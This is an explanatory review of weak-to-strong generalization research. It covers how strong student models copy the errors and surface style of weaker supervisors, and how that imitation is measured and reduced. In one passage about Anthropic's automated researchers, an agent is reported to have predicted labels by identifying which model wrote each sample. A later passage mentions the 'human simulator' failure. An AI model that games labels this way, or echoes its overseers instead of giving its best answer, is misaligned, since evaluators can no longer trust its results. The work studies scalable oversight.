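# How strong models copy the style, length and format of weak demonstrations

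## Weak demonstrations and the student trained on them

In weak-to-strong training, a language model (the strong student) learns from the outputs of a less capable one (the weak supervisor). The supervisor can supply short verdicts, such as "yes" or "no", or demonstrations, which are full written responses for the student to imitate. A demonstration contains a style, length and format as well as an answer. If the supervisor pads its replies, puts everything in numbered lists and hedges each claim, the student may start to do the same, even on questions where it would have given a shorter and better reply before the training.

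### A small model in place of people

When developers train one model on another's outputs, the teacher is usually the larger, stronger model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) reversed this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* to study a problem with human feedback. Developers steer current assistants with ratings and example responses from people, which works as long as people can tell a good response from a bad one. But a system more capable than its raters might write a million lines of complicated code, and no rater could reliably judge whether the code follows the user's instructions or is safe to run.

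No such system was available for experiments, so the OpenAI team used a small model in place of the people and a large model in place of the system more capable than they are. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) describes the arrangement in much the same way, with the small model in the role of "a human producing data". The experiment works with any two models of unequal ability and needs no human participants, and the researchers have the correct answers to score the student afterwards.

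Burns and colleagues hoped that the large model had already learned the task during pretraining, its initial training on a huge body of text, so that the supervisor would only have to draw the ability out. The risk is that the student just imitates its supervisor, and they warned that their setup may understate this risk. Future models will have been trained extensively to predict what people write, whereas today's large models have had no comparable training in predicting small models. Human supervisors may therefore be easier for a student to imitate than small models are.

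### Three models and one ratio

The experiment has three steps, and most later work keeps them:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct answers to some task. (Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already has its general training.) This model is the weak supervisor, and it then answers a fresh set of questions.
2. Fine-tune a large model on the supervisor's answers to those questions, mistakes included. This is the strong student.
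3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on the correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, a stand-in for everything the large model can do on the task.

All three then take the same test. The usual summary of the result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR, which EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, writes as a fraction:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

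In an image recognition example from Burns and colleagues, AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, labelled photographs for a much stronger vision model. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of the test, the student on 64.2%, and the ceiling model on 74.9%. The student therefore closed 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, which gives a PGR of 41.5%. A second student, with a less accurate network, got 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of 57.8%. The second student has a higher PGR despite being less accurate because its ceiling is lower, so PGR is of little use for comparing students.

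A PGR of 1 means that the student did as well with weak supervision as it would have with correct answers. EleutherAI points out that a student that copied its supervisor perfectly, including its mistakes, would score 0. In EleutherAI's own run, a model with half a billion parameters supervised one with eight billion, and the PGR was positive on all 21 datasets where the models' scores made a positive PGR possible.

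PGR reflects only the score the researcher chooses, so it can miss copied style. If that score is accuracy, a student could reach a PGR of 1 while writing every answer in its supervisor's style. PGR also leaves out how the strong model performed before any training on weak outputs. This matters even for accuracy, because in the chess experiments of Burns and colleagues, some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model with no fine-tuning. A positive PGR therefore does not show that the training helped.

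### One question answered two ways

A question might ask why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one in the same room. To get a label, a researcher pairs the question with a candidate answer, "because metal conducts heat away from the hand faster", and the weak supervisor marks it 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. Burns and colleagues converted their multiple-choice datasets to this form, but used "soft" labels, which give the supervisor's probability that the candidate is right, such as 0.8. Either way, the student receives a single number, and a label error occurs when that number indicates the wrong option.

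A demonstration from a weak model might look like this invented one:

> Great question! There are a few reasons why a metal spoon might feel colder than a wooden one.
>
> 1. **Conductivity:** Metal generally conducts heat better than wood, so it may draw warmth out of your hand more quickly.
> 2. **Temperature:** The metal spoon is probably a little colder than the room, since metals tend to lose heat fast.
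> 3. **Texture:** A smooth surface could touch more of your skin, which might add to the effect.
>
> In summary, a metal spoon usually feels colder mainly because it conducts heat well. I hope this helps!

The second item is false, since both spoons are at room temperature. This is an error of content, comparable to a label error. Everything else a student could learn from the passage is form. A stronger model on its own might have written: "Both spoons are at room temperature. Metal conducts heat away from the hand faster than wood does, so the skin cools faster and the spoon feels colder." That answer is 27 words long, compared with 90 for the demonstration, and the correct part of the demonstration doesn't need the greeting, list, bold type or summary.

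These are surface features: properties of a response that can change while its claims stay the same. Simple counts capture most of them.

| Surface feature | Ways to count it | In the spoon answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Words, characters or tokens | 90 words |
| Layout | Headers, lists, bold phrases, paragraphs | One list of 3 items, 3 bold phrases, no headers |
| Opening and closing | Share of responses with the same stock formula | "Great question!" and "I hope this helps!" |
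| Phrasing | Frequency of characteristic phrases, variety of vocabulary | "In summary" |
| Tone | Sentiment class, emoji, exclamation marks | Cheerful, 2 exclamation marks |
| Hedging | Hedging words per 100 words | 8 in 90 words ("might", "may", "probably" and so on) |

Several research groups have built such counts for other purposes. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) counted tokens, headers, bold elements and lists to correct a public leaderboard on which people vote between two models' answers. Length was by far the most influential of the four. Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added emoji and a five-step scale of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has the most complete inventory, with 25 measures of how alike two responses are, including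 whether they use the same opening and closing templates. None of the 25 specifically counts hedges. Hedging is also the hardest entry in the table to separate from content, because "probably" can weaken a claim as well as soften a tone, and a justified hedge is part of the content.

People can judge form separately from meaning. Qiu and colleagues asked eight annotators to rate 90 pairs of responses, once for meaning and once for form. The annotators agreed more about form (0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than about meaning (0.33). Their form ratings tracked the use of lists most closely, and length noticeably less closely. Embedding similarity, a common automatic measure that turns each text into a vector and compares the vectors, barely tracked the form ratings, so a researcher who checks for copying with embeddings alone could miss a student that has copied its supervisor's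 layout.

The form of a response also identifies the model that wrote it. Across 18 recent models, Qiu and colleagues compared the distance between two models' answers to a prompt with the distance between two answers from one model. On their scale, 1 means that different models differ no more than a single model differs from itself, and 0 means that they differ as much as randomly paired texts. Overall meaning scored 0.905, opening templates 0.115 and closing templates 0.101. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a classifier that can tell which model wrote a response, and traces part of the signal to characteristic phrases and formatting. A weak model's demonstrations are therefore likely to have a recognisable style that the student can learn.

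### Training on texts and scoring them

The standard way to train on demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. Language models write one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. During SFT, the model receives the question and the first part of the demonstration, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the demonstration's next token more probable. Training repeats this for every token in the demonstration, from "Great" to "helps!".

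Preference tuning, whose best-known form is direct preference optimization (DPO), trains a model on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The two responses may differ almost entirely in form. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) shows two correct answers to a request for five countries that start with S. The preferred answer opens with "Sure, here are five countries" and uses a numbered list, while the other gives five names separated by commas.

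Developers often apply SFT first and preference tuning afterwards. Qiu and colleagues followed two openly documented models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through their stages of training. Many of the differences between the two models in formatting, openings and closings became pronounced at SFT. Later stages widened the differences in headers and stock phrases and narrowed those in list density. The study covered only two models and did not test weak supervisors, but it suggests that SFT is a stage where models pick up habits of style and format.

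When there is no answer key for a student's free-form answers, researchers often score them with an LLM judge, a language model that grades a response or picks the better of two. The form of an answer can affect these scores too. AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark that uses an LLM judge, favored longer answers so strongly that developers could raise a model's score by making it wordier. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) uses regression to remove the effect of length, and the corrected scores agree better with human votes on Chatbot Arena. If a student has copied the length of its supervisor's answers, uncorrected scores could therefore hide a loss of content or show a gain that comes only from verbosity.

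### What the weak supervisor has supplied so far

Most experiments on weak-to-strong training never gave the student a demonstration. Burns and colleagues turned each of their 22 language datasets into a choice between two options. They also replaced the student's output layer, which normally scores every token in the vocabulary, with one that has two outputs, so the student could not write text or copy a style. In their chess experiments, the weak supervisor supplied a move, such as "Qxc1+", in a notation that can't vary in tone. In the third set of experiments, it judged which of two assistant replies was better. The students there recovered about a tenth of the performance gap, compared with half or more for the largest students on the language datasets. In all three settings, the students copied some of their supervisors' errors.

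The same paper's closest test of training on demonstrations was a side experiment. Before training the student on the comparisons, the team fine-tuned it on the text of the candidate replies, both good and bad, and PGR improved by roughly 10 to 20%. But people or stronger models may have written those replies, and the team left for future work a version that used only text from weaker models. The paper also listed "complicated generative tasks" as a future direction.

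The best-publicised recent study took a different direction. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6, working as autonomous researchers, had searched for better ways to train a strong student under a weak supervisor. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers who had spent seven days tuning earlier methods. The agents' best method transferred to mathematics (0.94) and, less well, to coding (0.47), but it brought no significant gain in a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems.

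*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, lists three test sets, which cover chat preferences, checking mathematical answers and checking code. All three are binary classification, and the weak model supplied labels. Anthropic's announcement for general readers, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), describes the weak model as "demonstrating what it considers ideal outputs", which the technical account does not support. A PGR of 0.97 on a classification test is evidence about the student's judgments, but not about whether it would copy its supervisor's length, layout or hedges.

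Style did play an indirect part in that study. Wen and colleagues had drawn the code samples from several models so that no single model's habits would reveal the labels. One of the agents grouped the samples by the model that had written them, worked out which models were more often right, and used that to predict the labels.

Other recent work follows the same pattern. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the protocol of Burns and colleagues, with one Qwen model labelling data for a larger one. In *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, Ye et al. remark that existing studies rely on binary classification. A large part of the literature on weak supervision, old and new, therefore does not test whether strong models copy style.

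A smaller group of studies does train the student on text from weak models. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) fine-tunes models on long reasoning traces (the steps a model writes before its final answer) from much weaker reasoners, and claims to be the first to do so. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) uses responses from weak models first for SFT and then for DPO. Some of the newest methods don't train on weak text. *Allspark* (2026) describes several that transfer only the change that training made to a weak model. The strong student generates the text it trains on, and the weak model influences it through adjustments to probabilities or to the training signal.

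## How copying surface features differs from copying wrong labels

The weak model's answer about the spoons contained one false claim, along with a greeting, a numbered list, eight hedges and a summary. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the student on every token of this answer in the same way. But a style is usually easier to learn than a mistake, because form and content differ in how many tokens they take up, how regularly they recur and how well the student can predict them.

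### What lowers the training loss

For a prompt x and a demonstration with tokens y₁, y₂, and so on, SFT minimises

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the student assigns to the demonstration's next token, given the prompt and the demonstration so far. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, and a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The formula does not depend on whether a token is true, or whether it belongs to a claim or a greeting.

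Some invented numbers show where the reductions come from. Suppose that each demonstration has 40 tokens that reflect the weak model's phrasing, and that learning the phrasing raises their probability from 0.2 to 0.8. Suppose also that 30% of the demonstrations contain a certain wrong fact, which depends on a single token, and that learning to predict it raises that token's probability from 0.01 to 0.5. The average reduction in loss per demonstration is then:

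- phrasing: 40 × ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 40 × ln 4 ≈ 55 nats
- wrong fact: 0.3 × ln(0.5 / 0.01) = 0.3 × ln 50 ≈ 1.2 nats

Learning the phrasing lowers the loss about 47 times as much as learning the wrong fact. The wrong fact lowers it more per token (3.9 nats against 1.4), because the student initially assigned it a very low probability, but the phrasing takes up many more tokens and appears in every text.

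The training signal is also much larger for phrasing than for the wrong fact. When a model trains on a token whose current probability is p, the gradient on that token's score (the number the model converts into a probability) has size 1 − p. At the start, this is 0.8 for each phrasing token and 0.99 for the wrong fact. The total per demonstration averages 32 for the 40 phrasing tokens and 0.3 for the wrong fact. Many of the 40 phrasing gradients also favour the same change inside the model. A shift towards a chattier register, for instance, can make a greeting, a hedge and a closing formula more likely on every topic. Learning a false claim about the temperature of spoons helps the model predict very little outside a few questions about heat.

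Both figures are somewhat too high. The figure of 1.2 nats applies only if the student can tell from the question when the mistake is coming. If it can't, and the other 70% of demonstrations state the correct fact, then raising the wrong token's probability lowers the right one's. The student then does best by giving the wrong token a probability of 0.3 every time, which reduces the gain to about 0.8 nats.

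The figure of 55 nats is based on 40 free choices, but in a real demonstration many style tokens follow from earlier ones. For example, after a first numbered item with a bold heading, any competent model gives a second one a high probability. Such tokens leave little to learn, so most of the gain comes from the opening and the few later points where the text could have gone another way. This also makes a style easy to learn, because once the student has learned to open the way its supervisor does, that opening makes the rest of the style likely.

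Comparisons of models before and after chat training suggest that 40 is a reasonable number for a 500-token reply. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) took responses from a chat version of Llama 2 and checked how the base model ranked each token. The base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. The remaining 7.8%, or 39 tokens in a 500-token reply, were mostly stylistic, such as discourse markers, while the two models mostly agreed on tokens that carried knowledge. *Nudging* (2024) repeated the analysis with Llama 2, Gemma 2 and OLMo models and found that the two versions disagreed more often where the base model was uncertain. Neither study involved a weak supervisor.

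In *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, Zhang and Wu (2024) studied how training on text from a specialised field changes a model. They had ChatGPT write test passages that varied only the topic, the style or the facts, then measured how fine-tuning changed the model's predictions on each kind. Predictions about topic and style shifted strongly, and learned knowledge accounted for only a small part of the effect. *The Imitation Game* (2026) reports a similar pattern in reasoning models, where much of the shift in token probabilities from supervised fine-tuning concerned what to say and how to present it. Reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards on its own answers, changed the base model's probabilities much less.

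*From Style to Facts*, however, uses a large set of fine-tuning experiments on Gemini 1.5 to argue that customising a model and teaching it new facts are not different in kind. It attributes differences in how well fine-tuning works to concrete features of the training data. The loss formula supports that view. A wrong fact that appeared in every demonstration in the same words would be as easy to learn as a greeting. Style has an advantage only because it usually recurs this consistently and individual mistakes usually don't.

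### Majority votes among errors and habits

Suppose a weak supervisor answers yes-or-no questions and gets a random 30% of them wrong. A student that minimises the loss on these answers will give the right answer a probability of 0.7 on every question. It will therefore be right every time if it picks the more likely answer.

Suppose that 60% of the supervisor's demonstrations open with a hedge, such as "There may be several reasons", and that nothing predicts which ones. The student learns to give a hedge a probability of 0.6. If it always picks the most likely opening, it hedges every time, more often than its supervisor did.

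Developers often let a model choose its tokens at random instead, with a setting called temperature that controls how strongly the choice favours likely options. At temperature 1 the model uses its learned probabilities unchanged. At lower temperatures it raises each probability to the power of 1/temperature and rescales, so likely options gain. For the two invented supervisors, this gives:

| What the supervisor does | Student at temperature 1 | Student at temperature 0.5 | Student picks the likeliest option |
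|---|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly in 70% of cases | 70% | 84% | 100% |
| Opens with a hedge in 60% of cases | 60% | 69% | 100% |

In both rows, the student always does what the supervisor did most of the time. This improves the answers because most of the supervisor's answers are right, whereas its usual opening is only a habit. The student can also drop a habit if most demonstrations lack it. For example, if a supervisor put an emoji in a fifth of its openings, its student could end up never using one.

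Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove the argument about answers in *Transcendence*. They consider a student that perfectly fits data from several experts and therefore learns the average of their probabilities. Answers drawn from that average can't score better than those of the best expert. At a low enough temperature, however, the student in effect takes a vote among the experts and can beat all of them. It can also beat a single expert whose errors are purely random. The researchers tested this by training small models on online chess games. A model trained only on players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature near zero. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed them, which the researchers link to a lack of diversity in its data.

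Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the vote on written sentences. They simulated experts who each knew some facts about a fictional world and had random false beliefs about the rest, then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small early language model, on paragraphs from them. With 100 experts each right about only 20% of the facts, the student completed more than 80% of the test sentences correctly when it picked the most likely token. At temperature 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert. All the experts used the same sentence pattern ("The … of … is …"), so no vote among them could have removed it.

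A single weak model is a worse source of labels than a hundred independent experts, because many of its errors are systematic. Abreu and colleagues point out that people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions, so a vote confirms them. One such misconception is that a metal spoon is colder than the room. If the weak model repeats this claim whenever the topic comes up, the student can learn it just as it learns the greeting. Whether the student copies a feature of the demonstrations depends on whether that feature is random or regular. Wrong answers can be either, but a model's style is regular almost by definition.

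In an appendix, Burns and colleagues separated the effects of random and systematic errors using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a frozen model's internal features. Weak supervisors could use only some of the features, while students could use all of them and so could in principle reproduce their supervisors' answers exactly. These students scored little better than their supervisors. The researchers then made labels as accurate as the supervisors' by flipping correct ones at random, and students trained on those were far more accurate than the labels. They also added random flips to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features. A student trained on these labels performed about as well as that supervisor had before the flips, so it had discarded the noise and kept the systematic errors.

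*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives a partial theoretical explanation for why the systematic part of a supervisor's error survives. It analyses students that learn by linear methods, and it measures their errors by squared error. Such a student inherits the part of its supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5. The student's error is 3 if the largest component of the supervisors' error lies outside what the student can represent, and 6, worse than the supervisors', if it lies inside. The theorems don't cover fine-tuning a language model, which isn't linear. By analogy, though, a large language model may well inherit a smaller model's style, since it can represent almost any manner of writing.

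### How far students copied wrong labels

The errors of real weak models fall between random flips and answers a student can reproduce exactly. To find out how often students picked up these errors, Burns and colleagues measured agreement, the share of test questions on which student and supervisor gave the same answer. Agreement above the supervisor's accuracy shows that the student repeated some of the supervisor's errors. If a supervisor is right on 70% of the questions, a student can match its correct answers on at most 70%, so agreement of 80% must include shared mistakes. With plain fine-tuning, agreement was high in all three of the paper's settings and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy.

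Unlimited training on weak labels would in theory make the student a perfect copy of its supervisor, with a PGR (the share of the performance gap recovered) of zero. In the experiments, which used limited data, the students first improved and then got worse. When the gap between the two models was large, accuracy on the true labels often began to fall before the student had seen the whole training set once. The team estimated how much this decline lowered PGR by stopping each run at its best point, which they could identify only with the true labels. This raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on the task of choosing between assistant replies. On the language datasets, it added 15 points compared with training to the end and 10 points compared with using the weak labels to decide when to stop. Stopping this way isn't a usable method, since anyone with enough true labels to do it would have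 less need of a weak supervisor.

Larger students copied their supervisors' answers less often, especially when those answers were wrong. The same trend appeared in chess and in choosing between replies. This surprised the researchers, because larger models have more capacity to fit their training labels and nothing in the training discouraged imitation. The researchers suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the mistakes of smaller models, at least with limited data. Earlier work on distillation, in which one model trains on another's predictions, reported similar difficulties.

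The most successful remedy on the language datasets was a confidence loss, which gives the student some credit for its own opinion:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's own rounded answer)

CE is cross-entropy, which is the same −log p as in SFT when the target is a single option. The rounded answer is the student's current prediction, rounded to 0 or 1. The team set the cut-off so that half of the examples in each batch counted as 1, which stopped the student from giving the same answer to everything. Over the first fifth of training, they raised α to 0.5, or to 0.75 for the largest students.

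The effect is the same as training on a label that mixes the supervisor's answer with the student's. Suppose the supervisor gives a probability of 0.3 that an answer is correct, while the student's rounded answer is 1. If the weight on the student's answer, α, is 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student trains towards its own answer even though the supervisor's label favours the opposite one.

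The loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest student with the smallest supervisor, but slightly hurt smaller students. It lowered the student's agreement with the supervisor mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong, and it reduced the benefit of stopping training at the ideal moment from 15 points to about 5. The loss relies on the student's initial predictions, so it can help only where those are better than the supervisor's.

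A student's differences from its supervisor can be useful in another way, according to Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They trained three students of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion, using 15 of the same language datasets and a confidence-weighted loss. Before training, they measured how far the two models already made the same mistakes. Raw agreement would be misleading, because two accurate models agree often by chance, so their measure, CAPA, corrects for this:

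CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two independent models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. If they agree on 91%, CAPA is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full version of CAPA uses the models' probabilities as well as their final answers, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

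Students gained more from training when they had less in common with their supervisors. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. The models' starting accuracy therefore explains much of the first figure. The weak supervisors, after fine-tuning on the correct answers, averaged 79.2%, higher than the students' 75.1% before training. Training raised the students' average to 82.5%, against a ceiling of 86.3%.

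Goel and colleagues then sorted the test questions by whether the supervisor was right and whether a copy of the student trained on correct answers was right. On questions that only this copy got right, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was correct 71.9% of the time. In the other 28% or so, it gave the supervisor's wrong answer even though the same model could have learned the right one. On questions that only the supervisor got right, the student was correct 42.2% of the time, which the researchers attribute to knowledge it gained from the supervisor. Some of these successes could be luck, since each question has only two possible answers and two training runs of the same model also differ. If the researchers are right, suppressing all imitation would also remove correct answers that the student wouldn't have reached alone.

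### Measures and remedies on long texts

Agreement above the supervisor's accuracy showed that students copied wrong labels. This test doesn't work for written explanations. Two models that explain why a metal spoon feels cold will almost never write the same 90 words, so exact agreement would be close to zero whatever the student had learned. A researcher can instead check single features, such as whether a response contains a list. Because a list is neither right nor wrong, there is no accuracy to compare the result with, and the comparison has to be with the untouched student. If the supervisor uses lists in 80% of its responses, the untouched student in 50% and the trained student in 74%, the student has moved 24 of the 30 points towards its supervisor, or 80% of the way. The calculation resembles PGR, except that a high value means more imitation.

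CAPA has a similar limitation because it needs a fixed set of options to compare. Goel and colleagues left free text to future work because existing measures of text similarity are affected by syntax and style as well as meaning. A researcher studying surface copying would want to measure style and meaning separately, since a single similarity score would mix them.

The SFT loss can also measure imitation of full texts, using the probability the student assigns to held-out demonstrations. Burns and colleagues found that larger students matched their supervisors' errors less well by cross-entropy too, but their cross-entropy covered only two possible answers. The trend could easily reverse on full texts, because larger language models generally predict ordinary prose better than smaller ones do, and most of a demonstration is ordinary prose. The results on labels are therefore no reason to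 expect larger students to copy style less.

Early stopping looks less promising for texts than for labels. It helped with labels because the students became more accurate before they began to fit their supervisors' errors, but students may learn style before either happens. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) reports that a model can learn which words tend to appear together faster than it learns the fact that connects them. The word patterns can be enough to bring the loss to zero, which leaves no signal for learning the fact. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes a related problem in models that learned facts about one set of individuals and were then trained on a new set. Within a few hundred steps, their performance on the old facts collapsed, while they had learned very little about the new individuals. Including some of the old data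 in the new training reduced the forgetting.

Neither of these studies used a weak supervisor, but they raise the possibility that a student stopped early would have picked up its supervisor's style and lost some knowledge without yet gaining anything from the content. A stopping rule based on correct answers wouldn't detect the change in style.

The confidence loss doesn't transfer directly to text generation. Its balancing step assumes that the designer knows roughly how often each answer should occur, and Burns and colleagues say this is practical only with a small number of classes. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, with no natural target frequency for each. One could drop the balancing and reinforce the student's most likely token at each position, but the student makes that prediction after reading the supervisor's text up to that point. After "Great question!" and two numbered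 items, a strong model may well predict a third item, and the loss would then reinforce the list. It would favour the student's own style mainly at the opening, before the supervisor's text has set a pattern.

The product loss, a variant in the paper's appendix, looks easier to adapt. It multiplies the supervisor's probability for each option by the student's, rescales the products to sum to 1, and uses them as the target. It beat plain fine-tuning on two language tasks in early tests but did worse than the main confidence loss. The researchers thought it might work for generated text because it needs no comparison across a batch.

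An invented example with two options at each position suggests what would happen. Suppose the supervisor gives a false claim 0.8 and the student gives it 0.01. Multiplying the two models' probabilities yields 0.008 for the false claim and 0.198 for the alternative, so after normalizing, the false claim's target is only 0.04. If the supervisor instead gives 0.8 to a hedged opening and the student gives it 0.2, both products are 0.16 and the target is 0.5. Once the student reaches 0.5, the target rises to 0.8 and then to 0.94, which is higher than the supervisor's own rate. The loss preserves the student's confident predictions, but a strong model may be confident about physics without firmly preferring one opening over another. The method also requires the supervisor's probabilities for every token. If the researcher has only the finished text, each written token counts as certain and the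 method becomes ordinary SFT.

Removing uncertain examples doesn't address style either. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the 5% to 20% of labels the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate. On long texts, such a filter might remove some false claims, but the weak model's confident answers are still in its usual style.

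The team also tried to limit how far training could change the student, using stronger weight decay, dropout and LoRA (a method that restricts fine-tuning to small updates), but found no significant improvement. Their students were already poor at fitting the supervisors' errors, so there was little imitation to prevent. The team suggests in a footnote that such limits could matter more when the strong model fits the weak labels well. Strong models probably do fit style well, so the result for labels doesn't show whether these methods would reduce the copying of style.

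### When imitation is easy

Some mistakes are easier to learn than others, even at the same error rate. Burns and colleagues took correct labels and flipped enough of them to match a weak model's accuracy. They chose which labels to flip in several ways, including at random, by picking the questions with the longest text, and by picking those on which a correctly trained strong model was most confident. The students' results varied widely. Students trained on random errors often kept improving throughout training. When the longest questions had the wrong labels, students learned the errors much faster than they learned a real weak model's errors. A simple, visible rule is easy to learn, whether it depends on the length of the question, as it did here, or on a surface feature of the response.

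In the most extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to every question that gave the weak model's verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", and asked for the student's own. The student could then copy the supervisor just by reading the prompt. With plain fine-tuning, average PGR fell from around 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046, though the results varied a good deal between tasks. The confidence loss can therefore fail when the supervisor is easy to imitate.

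SFT on long texts partly resembles that test, because the student learns to predict each demonstration's later tokens from its earlier ones. The first two items of a list reveal the format of the third, much as the added sentence revealed the label. But in the experiment the prompt also included the supervisor's opinion at test time, whereas a student answering a new question has no demonstration to continue. It has to produce the opening itself, which is one of the parts that training changes most.

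The test is relevant to a warning by Burns and colleagues that their results may be too optimistic, because people may be easier to imitate than small models. A future model trained on human supervision might give the answer a person would give, even when it could give a better one. Earlier theoretical work called this failure the "human simulator".

Large models may already be able to copy some surface features of smaller models easily. Style is much easier to copy than label errors, because copying errors requires the large model to work out which questions the smaller one gets wrong. It doesn't need to do this to write a numbered list, a cheerful greeting or a cautious "may", all of which appeared many times in its pretraining data.

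## Length, formatting, phrasing and hedging

Several studies have measured how fine-tuning changes a student's formatting, length or wording, but few used a weak supervisor. The teacher was usually stronger than the student, and in the most carefully controlled experiment the two were the same model. These experiments can show how readily a model picks up a habit from its training texts, but not whether a strong student would resist a habit that came from a weaker model.

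### Bold headings

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) studied a feature that is easy to count, the number of bold section headings in a response. They took prompts from the training set of the chat model Tülu 3 and added the sentence "Include bolded sections in your response." To produce training texts, they replaced this sentence with a request for an exact number of sections and gave the prompts to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. A script kept only the responses with the requested number.

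The team then trained the same Llama model on 16,384 examples. Because the student had written the texts itself, they differed from its usual responses mainly in the number of bold sections. The results for new prompts were:

| Training | Training responses | Average bold sections afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 sections | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 sections | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 sections | 2.9 |
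| DPO | 3 sections preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 sections preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 sections preferred to another 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on the two- and three-section responses moved the student's section count part of the way towards that of its examples. With three-section examples, the student started 2.9 sections away and moved 1.5 closer, about half the distance. With two-section examples, it moved about three quarters of the distance. The student may have stopped partway because the training was short, with at most two passes through the data and 64 updates per pass.

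DPO on the same kind of text, by contrast, raised the average number of sections to 81.1, although no training response had more than three. The team had paired three-section responses with two-section ones and trained the model to prefer the former. Few of the counted sections were real. In the paper's sample answer, about a problem in graph theory, the trained model put almost every word in bold, which raised the count from 5 to 89.

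A simplified model of the student shows why the two methods behave so differently. Suppose it writes one bold section, then either adds another with probability q or stops with probability 1 − q, and faces the same choice after every section. It will write 1 / (1 − q) sections on average, so an average of 5.9 corresponds to q = 0.83. The probability of exactly three sections is q × q × (1 − q), and SFT on three-section responses minimises

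SFT loss = −[2 log q + log(1 − q)]

Raising q makes the student more likely to write the second and third sections but less likely to stop after the third. The loss is lowest at q = 2/3, where the student averages three sections, so training lowers q for a student that starts at 0.83. The same calculation gives an average of two sections when the responses have two, and nine when they have nine.

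DPO compares two responses:

DPO loss = −log σ(β × [gain of chosen response − gain of rejected response])

Each gain is the change in the response's log-probability since training began, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. In the simplified model, a three-section response has probability q²(1 − q) and a two-section response has probability q(1 − q). The stopping factor, 1 − q, cancels, so the two log-probabilities differ by log q. If the three-section response is preferred, the loss keeps falling as q rises towards 1, so it doesn't hold the average number of sections at three. If the two-section response is preferred, the loss pushes q down. If both responses have three sections, q cancels too and the average should not change. The three DPO results in the table match these predictions.

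The simplified model also explains why the increase was so large. The average goes from 5.9 to 81.1 when q rises from 0.83 to 0.988, so a modest change in one probability is enough. A real language model could have learned to write a third section and then stop, as the preferred responses did, but this one learned a general preference for bold type. (Geng and colleagues also divided each log-probability by the length of the response. If length grows in proportion to the number of sections, the loss still pushes q in the same direction.)

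The student trained on nine-section responses doesn't fit the account of SFT. Its average number of bold phrases should have risen from 5.9 towards 9, but it reached 24.6, about six times the expected rise. Geng and colleagues do not explain this. A few very long responses may have raised the average. If 95% of the responses had nine bold phrases and 5% got stuck in a loop and had 320, the average would be about 24.6. Small errors in learning when to stop also have large effects at this level, since increasing q from 0.89 to 0.96 raises the average from nine to 24.6.

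The choice of training settings may also have contributed. The team tried three learning rates and one or two passes through the data, then kept the settings that did best on a validation set, but the paper does not define "best" for this experiment. If it meant the most bold sections, the selection would have favoured settings that made the nine-section student overshoot and left the two- and three-section students closer to their original 5.9 sections.

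The experiment suggests that SFT on responses from a weak supervisor that uses few headings would make a strong student use fewer too. It doesn't test this directly, because the student may learn more easily from its own prose than from another model's. In a separate experiment with responses from older and weaker chat models, the team reported benchmark scores but not formatting.

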